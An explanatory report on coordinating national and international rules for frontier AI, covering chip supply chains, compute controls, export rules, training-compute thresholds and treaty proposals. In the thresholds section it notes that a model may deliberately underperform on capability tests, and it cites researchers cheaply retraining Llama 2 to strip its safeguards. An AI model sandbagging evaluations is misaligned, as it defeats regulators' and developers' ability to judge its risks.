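# Coordinating National and International Rules on Frontier AI: Chips, Computing Power, Models and Enforcement

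## What is being regulated, and why national rules are not enough

Governments regulate frontier AI through rules on frontier models and on the chips and data centres needed to build and run them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, sorts the dangers into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and malfunction, which includes people losing control of the system. The companies that design, manufacture and house the chips and train models on them are in different countries, and so are the people who use the models.

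As of December 2026, the AI rules in force include the EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI, a South Korean framework law and a California transparency law. No binding treaty limits the chips, computing power or training behind frontier models.

### Basic terms

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces in response to any input. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

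Compute is the computing power that AI requires. A model's training compute is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in its training run, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The EU AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A chip doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or more than 300 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days, though real runs are less efficient. Frontier training needs so many chips that it happens in large data centres, which are hard to hide. This is why many proposals start from hardware.

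Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, though the total grows with the number of users. Deployment means putting the model to use, often by releasing it to the public through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests over the network and receive replies. A developer can also deploy a model only among its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. A rule that applies only from public release does not cover those systems.

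### From chip to user

Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, is an example of a single product over which many governments have some authority. The first stage of its production is chip design, and large American firms do most of this work. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Amazon also designs its own chips, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. The United States has the main authority over this stage, and its export rules cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods.

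TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run most of the factories that fabricate chips, though some plants in the United States have begun production with public subsidies. Memory comes from the American firm Micron and from Asian makers. The most advanced factories also need a type of lithography machine made only by the Dutch firm ASML (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). So Taiwan and South Korea govern the factories, and the Netherlands can refuse an export licence for the machines inside them. Anthropic has told investors that it relies for much of its computing capacity on a handful of chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia, according to Chen (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*.

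Server makers in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico, then build the chips into racks. Carpinelli and colleagues say this segment is much harder to trace than the others because a rack contains thousands of parts from many suppliers. Each customs authority has power only over the shipments that cross its own border.

Anthropic rents much of the computing capacity it trains on. Its agreement with Amazon commits it to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and secures up to five gigawatts of capacity. By most estimates, about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and a large part of the rest is in China. The state where a data centre stands can license the building, demand records and send inspectors, while the developer's home state can regulate the developer. These may be different states, because a company can rent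 chips in another country and operate them over a network, which is known as remote access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can use such rentals to get around controls that depend on where a chip is or where it was shipped.

Once training ends, the weights sit on servers that the developer controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in the legal analysis *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for US export law because they are the technology itself. A control on them would hardly affect ordinary customers, who receive only the model's replies, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall those copies.

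Once a model is released, the governments of its users can regulate it too. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, and the company is expanding inference in Asia and Europe. A state can set conditions on sales in its territory even when the developer, the chips and the weights are all elsewhere.

One government's order can affect AI users worldwide, as the United States showed on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's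 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

This episode is evidence against the claim that national rules are powerless, since one letter from one department made a frontier model unavailable worldwide. The letter worked because the developer was American and had not released the weights. It would have had no effect on a Chinese model, or on one whose weights were already public. Users abroad lost access without their own governments having any part in the decision. The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access.

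### National law, regulatory cooperation and treaties

National law has the strongest enforcement powers but covers the fewest people. It can require a company to test a model, publish its safety procedures or report accidents, and punish violations with fines or a ban on sales. EU law is included here because EU bodies can penalise companies directly. A government can use these powers against firms on its territory, firms that sell there and, through export controls, some foreign buyers of its goods. It cannot send inspectors into a data centre abroad, and it has little power over a foreign developer with no business in the country. Governments also do not always choose compulsion. The White House order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement, as the law firm HSF Kramer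 (2026) explains. The order against Anthropic ten days later most likely relied on older export law.

Regulators can also cooperate without new laws by exchanging information, testing models jointly and agreeing on common methods. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two examples from 2023: a code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, and a summit in Britain at which 28 nations agreed to commission a joint scientific report. Such arrangements start quickly and are easy to revise, but they are not binding. A developer that ignores the G7 code breaks no law unless a government has written the code into law, and a government can stop cooperating without breaching any obligation to the others.

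A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and they must then pass their own laws to bind companies. It can require governments to do things that are voluntary under informal cooperation, such as licensing their data centres or admitting foreign inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold. Above it, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause in development. Countries that did not join could ignore these rules, and no international police force exists to enforce them against a powerful member that cheats. One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on chips or training.

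These instruments can operate side by side, and the Carnegie Endowment expects them to do so as part of what scholars of international relations call a regime complex, a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and no authority above them. Such a system can begin before states agree on a treaty, and a small group of willing states can act where the UN would stall. It can also leave gaps, duplicate work and let a dissatisfied government choose the forum it likes best.

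### Why coordinate

National rules are not enough, most obviously because harm crosses borders. A model built in one country can help an attacker in a second damage a hospital network in a third, and the victim's government may have no authority over the developer or the attacker. Reliance on a few models makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a small number of systems, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, so a fault in one model can spread to all the services built on it.

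Competition between countries may also weaken national rules. If strict rules slow a company down, it may move its work to a more lenient country, and a government that foresees this may not write the strict rules in the first place. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the documents for its stock-market listing, which warn that tighter regulation in Western countries could let rivals in less regulated places innovate and grow faster (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a refusal to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Companies use such filings to warn investors of whatever might hurt the business, and they have an obvious interest in lighter rules, so the filing is good evidence that the incentive exists but doesn't show that any company has moved. Moving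 would be expensive for a frontier developer, which needs scarce staff and vast amounts of hardware, about half of which is in one country. Renting chips abroad is a cheaper way to avoid strict rules and probably deserves more attention.

Separate rules can also duplicate or contradict each other. Two regulators may demand the same test in different formats, or one may forbid what the other requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. The first reason Scholefield and colleagues give for international agreement is practical. The hardware supply chain is global, so a state that wants to check whether others are keeping a promise will need help from the countries along that chain.

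### Why not

The most direct drawback of common rules is the loss of benefits from AI. The Carnegie Endowment lists medicine, poverty relief, education and action on climate change among the areas AI could improve, and notes that policy discussion in poorer countries focuses more on these opportunities than on the dangers. A mistaken global rule deprives every country of these benefits, rather than just one as a national rule would, and leaves no country outside it whose results could reveal the mistake.

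Negotiation is also slow. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years even within one country. In November 2026, scores of states ended a UN conference on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, they agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Weapons are a harder subject than the testing of commercial models because states are reluctant to restrict their own armed forces. But frontier models also have military uses, and the same governments would be negotiating. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

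International rules also raise the question of who would hold power. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over bottlenecks such as advanced chips can give states and companies power over others without military superiority. A regime that works through those bottlenecks would strengthen the countries that already control them, and those countries could use the regime to protect their own industries. Some treaty proposals would permit the most advanced development only in a single international laboratory, which would end the race between developers but put the most powerful models under one institution's control. Inspections raise a related fear, since even a data centre's location or size may reveal something a government regards as a military secret.

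Finally, nobody yet knows which rules work. The EU, China and the United States have taken different approaches, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to tell in detail how the newest laws will affect risks. Until that is clearer, differences between national rules have some value, because one country can try a reporting duty, another can try a licence, and the rest can learn from the results. This argument is strong where a failed experiment mainly hurts the country that ran it, as with the format of a safety report or the size of a fine. It is much weaker for a model that helps people make biological weapons, or for weights that anyone can copy once they are public, because other countries share the damage without having had a say in the experiment.

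## Choosing which inputs to control

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled staff to build a frontier model. A regulator can try to control any of these inputs or the finished weights, or it can regulate only how people use models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why regulating only use would not prevent the worst harms. A single copy of a model runs on so few chips that no regulator could find every copy. A model can also cause damage far from where someone deployed it, for example by designing a pathogen that spreads among people who never used the model.

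### The four tests

Sastry and colleagues judge an input by four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who has it and roughly where it is, excludable if someone can deny access to it, and quantifiable if a regulator can measure how much of it a developer has. Its supply chain is concentrated if only a few firms provide it, in which case rules for those firms affect everyone.

Physical goods do better on these tests than information does. A chip running one developer's calculations cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. A file has neither property, because anyone with access can copy it almost for free. The original owner still has the file afterward, so nothing goes missing to reveal the copying.

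Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four tests. The last four rows of the table give their ratings for the other inputs and for trained models. The first six rows split compute into its parts. The ratings in those rows are judgements based on supply data up to late 2026.

| Input | Detect | Deny | Count | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | High | High | High | High (ASML only) |
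| Advanced packaging | High | High | Medium | High (mainly TSMC) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Medium | Medium | High | High (three firms) |
| Finished AI chips | Medium | Medium | High | High (few designers, one main factory owner) |
| Data centres | High if large | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rented computing | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Model weights | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
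| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The AI hardware supply chain is unusually concentrated, even by the standards of arms control. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59.

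### Lithography, packaging and memory

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a second supplier is unlikely to appear soon.

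The control on these machines has not stopped China from making AI chips, but it has limited their quality and raised their cost. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints a layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

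It is also a broad control, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use advanced logic too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of the world's supply in 2025. A country that cannot buy lithography machines loses the ability to make these other products competitively. A worldwide cap on advanced logic would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

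High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are much closer to being AI-only goods. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging. The same four designers used over 90% of both by value in 2025, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity. Restricting either one would do little harm to phone makers, but suppliers would lose sales and AI users in the affected countries would pay more. Memory is already the largest expense among AI chip components, and its share of spending on them rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

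The component in shortest supply also changes. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027, and advanced logic to become scarcer as newer chips move to finer manufacturing processes. Controls on a component have the most effect while it is scarce, so every year or two a regulator has to review which component to control.

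Advance warning also weakens such controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US restrictions closed that market. By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects the supply to last until sometime in 2026. Stockpiling thus delayed much of the control's effect by well over a year.

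### Chips, data centres and rented computing

Finished chips are easy to count because each model has a known speed, so analysts can add up different types as H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them on paper. The count is less precise than it looks because chips of equal speed can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes those features, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

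Denying access to chips is harder than counting them, because a chip is small and valuable enough to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Chip controls also burden legitimate buyers, who face paperwork and delays or cannot buy at all because of where they are. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and small-scale computing from any such controls, which would spare nearly all computer users.

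A large data centre is hard to hide because of its power supply and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that below this size sites quickly become hard to tell from other commercial buildings. A state can also refuse a site permits or a grid connection. The main burden on operators is disclosure. Cloud companies keep the location and capacity of their sites confidential for security reasons, and a regulator holding this information for all of them would be an attractive target for spies.

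A provider of rented computing can cut off a customer within minutes, without recovering any hardware. Ownership is fairly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a provider may know only who pays and for how many hours, and without mandatory identity checks a government knows even less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that until the United States has such checks, it cannot tell what Chinese users do with its compute.

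Checks on customers also intrude on their privacy and trade secrets. In 2024, renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP cost at least $100 million, so checks starting at that threshold would have affected only large companies. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a fixed threshold would gradually cover much of the AI industry as ordinary compute use grows.

### Weights, data, algorithms and people

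Weights are controllable while they stay on the developer's servers, because few companies can produce a frontier model and each can guard its own files. Once the weights are public, a court can order the original website to take them down, but every copy already downloaded still works without contact with the developer. Users are hard to find because running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips for a very large model and far fewer for a small one. They can also remove the safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to retrain a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public, until it answered most requests for harmful information. Theft has the same result as publication, except that the developer may not know about it.

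A ban on publishing weights would also have drawbacks. Universities and small companies adapt open models that they could not afford to train, and some organisations run them on their own machines to avoid sending confidential data to a supplier. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a model that could help with biological weapons, but they are harder to justify for one whose abilities are already widely available.

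Training data is scattered across the internet and many private collections, and controls on it would affect anyone who gathers text or images. A narrower rule is more plausible where a few laboratories hold the dangerous data, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus. Algorithms spread through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Such restrictions can leave a country worse off, because its own researchers obey them while foreign competitors do not.

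Governments already influence where skilled people work, mainly through visas and research funding. Going further would interfere with freedom of movement and association. Governments would also struggle to identify whom to restrict, because citation counts and similar measures poorly predict what a researcher could build.

Compute is the best available choice on these tests. But the tests measure only how well a government can control an input, and the input must also matter enough to the result. Belfield acknowledges that his case depends on this and would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

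### Better algorithms, copied outputs and open weights

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, and cheaper chips reduce the price of that compute. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 after three years and about 6,000 after four, and a data centre with 6,000 chips is too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a control stops working its enforcement breaking point, and they expect the search for hidden sites to reach that point before chip tracking does.

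Sastry and colleagues reply that the same improvements help the developers with the most chips build even better models. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a small number of companies that a regulator can identify. This answers critics who say that compute controls will stop working at the frontier, but it doesn't address dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, because that level becomes cheaper to reach every year. Compute controls can only delay those dangers, and in some fields they may not do even that. AlphaFold 2, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what general models of the GPT-4 class needed.

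Scarcity also encourages efficiency. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis report that Chinese companies have adapted to their shortage of chips by processing more requests at once and by splitting the work of answering between different machines. These adaptations had not replaced good chips, however. SemiAnalysis adds that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, still produced most of its output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

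Developers can also use distillation, which means sending many questions to a rival's stronger model and training their own model on the answers. This saves much of the experimentation that the stronger model required. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because the answers arrive through an ordinary customer account. But a developer needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation is better suited to following the leaders than to overtaking them. The developer also needs thousands of chips to serve millions of users. To limit distillation, regulators would do better to require checks on customers who send suspicious volumes of questions than to tighten chip rules further.

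Open weights weaken the case for controlling compute because they let people use a model they could not have trained. A group with a few dozen chips can run a system that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Compute controls can still reach the original developer before release, and anyone who wants to run the model on a large scale, but they cannot stop a small group from running a single copy. A regime based on chips therefore also needs a rule about which models developers may publish. That rule must apply in every country with a capable developer, because a model released in one country can be downloaded in others.

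### China's own chip industry

Export controls may push China into building a supply chain that no foreign government can influence. Sastry and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and it is now a common argument against the controls. Zhang (2026) makes the argument in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noting that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had risen 613% in a year. CXMT credits greater capacity and high prices during a general memory shortage, so the increase does not show that the company has mastered the kind of memory AI chips need, though the revenue gives it money to try.

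Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output will equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

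This last number should grow. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that the company would start production within two months even though only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was selling chips with its own version without naming the manufacturer.

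Epoch AI forecasts that, counting only Chinese-made supplies for Huawei, Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap in computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On this forecast, memory controls lose much of their force within two years, while lithography controls, which keep Huawei's processors slow, become more important. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

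*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that Huawei cannot catch up and that the United States should keep its controls. Others point to forecasts, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, that domestic chips will soon supply 90% of the Chinese market. Both claims can be true, because a country that cannot freely import chips will buy mostly its own, however few or slow they are. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that Epoch AI found to be falling.

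So far, the critics seem right about the direction of Chinese industry but too optimistic about its speed. Still, a small share of a very large total is a lot of computing power. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 would fill eight clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and one such cluster running at full speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. It would take longer in practice because of weaker software and slower connections. The controls limit how many models China can train and how many users it can serve. They are a poor way to ensure that nobody there trains one particular dangerous model, and other governments would need China's agreement to prevent that.

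### How a regulator could tell that a control has stopped working

Prices give an early indication of whether a control is working. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). That suggests memory was still hard to get. But memory was scarce everywhere in 2026, so it is more useful to compare what Chinese and other buyers pay for the same part. If the gap shrinks while the control is in force, the restricted buyers have probably found another source.

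Taking chips apart can show where their parts come from. When analysts opened Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which meant that China had not yet replaced its foreign suppliers. If the next generation contains large numbers of Chinese memory chips, and the share of CXMT's chips that work approaches SK Hynix's, the control on memory will have achieved most of what it can. Foreign parts with recent production dates would mean that the control still matters but smugglers are getting round it, so enforcement needs to improve.

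The number of untraced chips also matters, because if it grew, a regulator could no longer say with confidence who could carry out a large training run. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think further work could reduce the remainder to around a million.

None of these measures would reveal whether regulators were losing control because of better algorithms or distillation. To detect that, a regulator has to test the models themselves, including those from developers with little known compute, and record how long each dangerous ability takes to spread from the leading companies to everyone else. If a developer with few known chips matches a recent frontier model, the regulator needs to find out whether the developer had hidden hardware, trained on a rival's outputs or discovered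 a better method, because stricter chip controls could fix only the first of these.

It also helps to decide in advance when to stop relying on a control. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable threshold for controls that depend on finding data centres, though it rests on a single study and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Once a dangerous ability needs less hardware than that, the regulator has to rely on safeguards in the models and on defences against misuse, such as better screening of DNA orders. Those take years to build, and Sastry and colleagues suggest developing them with the help of the large computing resources that governments can still control.

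## Setting the thresholds that trigger duties

Developers above a threshold may have to notify a regulator, test their models or apply for a licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, so a threshold is always a compromise between what a regulator cares about and what it can measure. For example, a model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but EU law presumes a systemic risk only in the larger one.

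### What to measure

Most AI thresholds use training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) made the first full case for this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities.

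Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Passing the threshold can oblige a developer to report and test a model, and perhaps to take a few precautions such as guarding the weights, but any lasting safeguards should depend on the test results. More generally, they propose that a crude measure should trigger only duties that impose little burden and can be reversed.

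Measured capability is much closer to what regulators worry about. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, under which a model that reaches a given ability gets stronger security and tighter release limits. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and testers can miss an ability that a better prompt would have revealed. A company can also choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform.

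Some duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as the model. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to verify, and using it spares small firms the heaviest paperwork, but it misses state laboratories and well-funded companies that sell nothing. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a training run has to be larger to reach a fixed cost threshold.

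For hardware, regulators use the speed of a chip or cluster, which they can know before anyone decides what to run on it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts for their views on 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, but they were divided over the role of training compute.

### Estimating training compute

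A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

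Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but only about a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53. The model would therefore be subject to the EU's rules for systemic risk but not to SB 53.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed, and 40% of that is a reasonable rate for a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 105 days to train this model. If the developer's rental records showed 300 days on the same chips, the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the developer had trained.

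Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only these active parameters. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

Laws also have to define what counts as training. Under the EU AI Act's explanatory text, the total includes all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on smaller, specialised data) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that thousands of downstream companies fine-tune models and would otherwise have to recalculate the total each time. Counting only pre-training was a sensible simplification in 2024,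 but it is harder to defend for models that developers then train at length on reasoning problems, so the EU's broader count is now the safer choice.

### Measuring chips and clusters

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by bit length puts calculations with shorter and longer numbers on the same scale. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both.

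Data sheet figures can mislead. NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the fastest H100 card, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* puts the speed without sparsity at half that. The TPP is therefore about 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. An older US rule supports this calculation. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

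The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, has used total processing performance (TPP) for single chips and for whole data centres. Since January 2026, it has considered some sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, as PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains. The memory condition compensates for TPP measuring only calculation.

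The rule for data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or about 990 of the slower version that fits a standard server slot. Data centres that are networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips across linked buildings.

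At 40% of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would take 386 days, and 10<sup>26</sup> more than ten years. With 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for much of their training, these times could fall by about half. A customer who stays under the limit at one data centre therefore cannot quickly train a large model from scratch there, but could fine-tune an existing one or run it for many users. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the control as covering computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models. The figure of 12 million may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

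### Thresholds in treaty proposals

The thresholds proposed for international agreements differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which gave figures. Those four, all published in 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

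| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Cluster banned above | Cluster regulated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second |

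MIRI would ban a training run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while Aguirre and Miotti would not even require a licence for it. Developers have already released models trained with about this much compute. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

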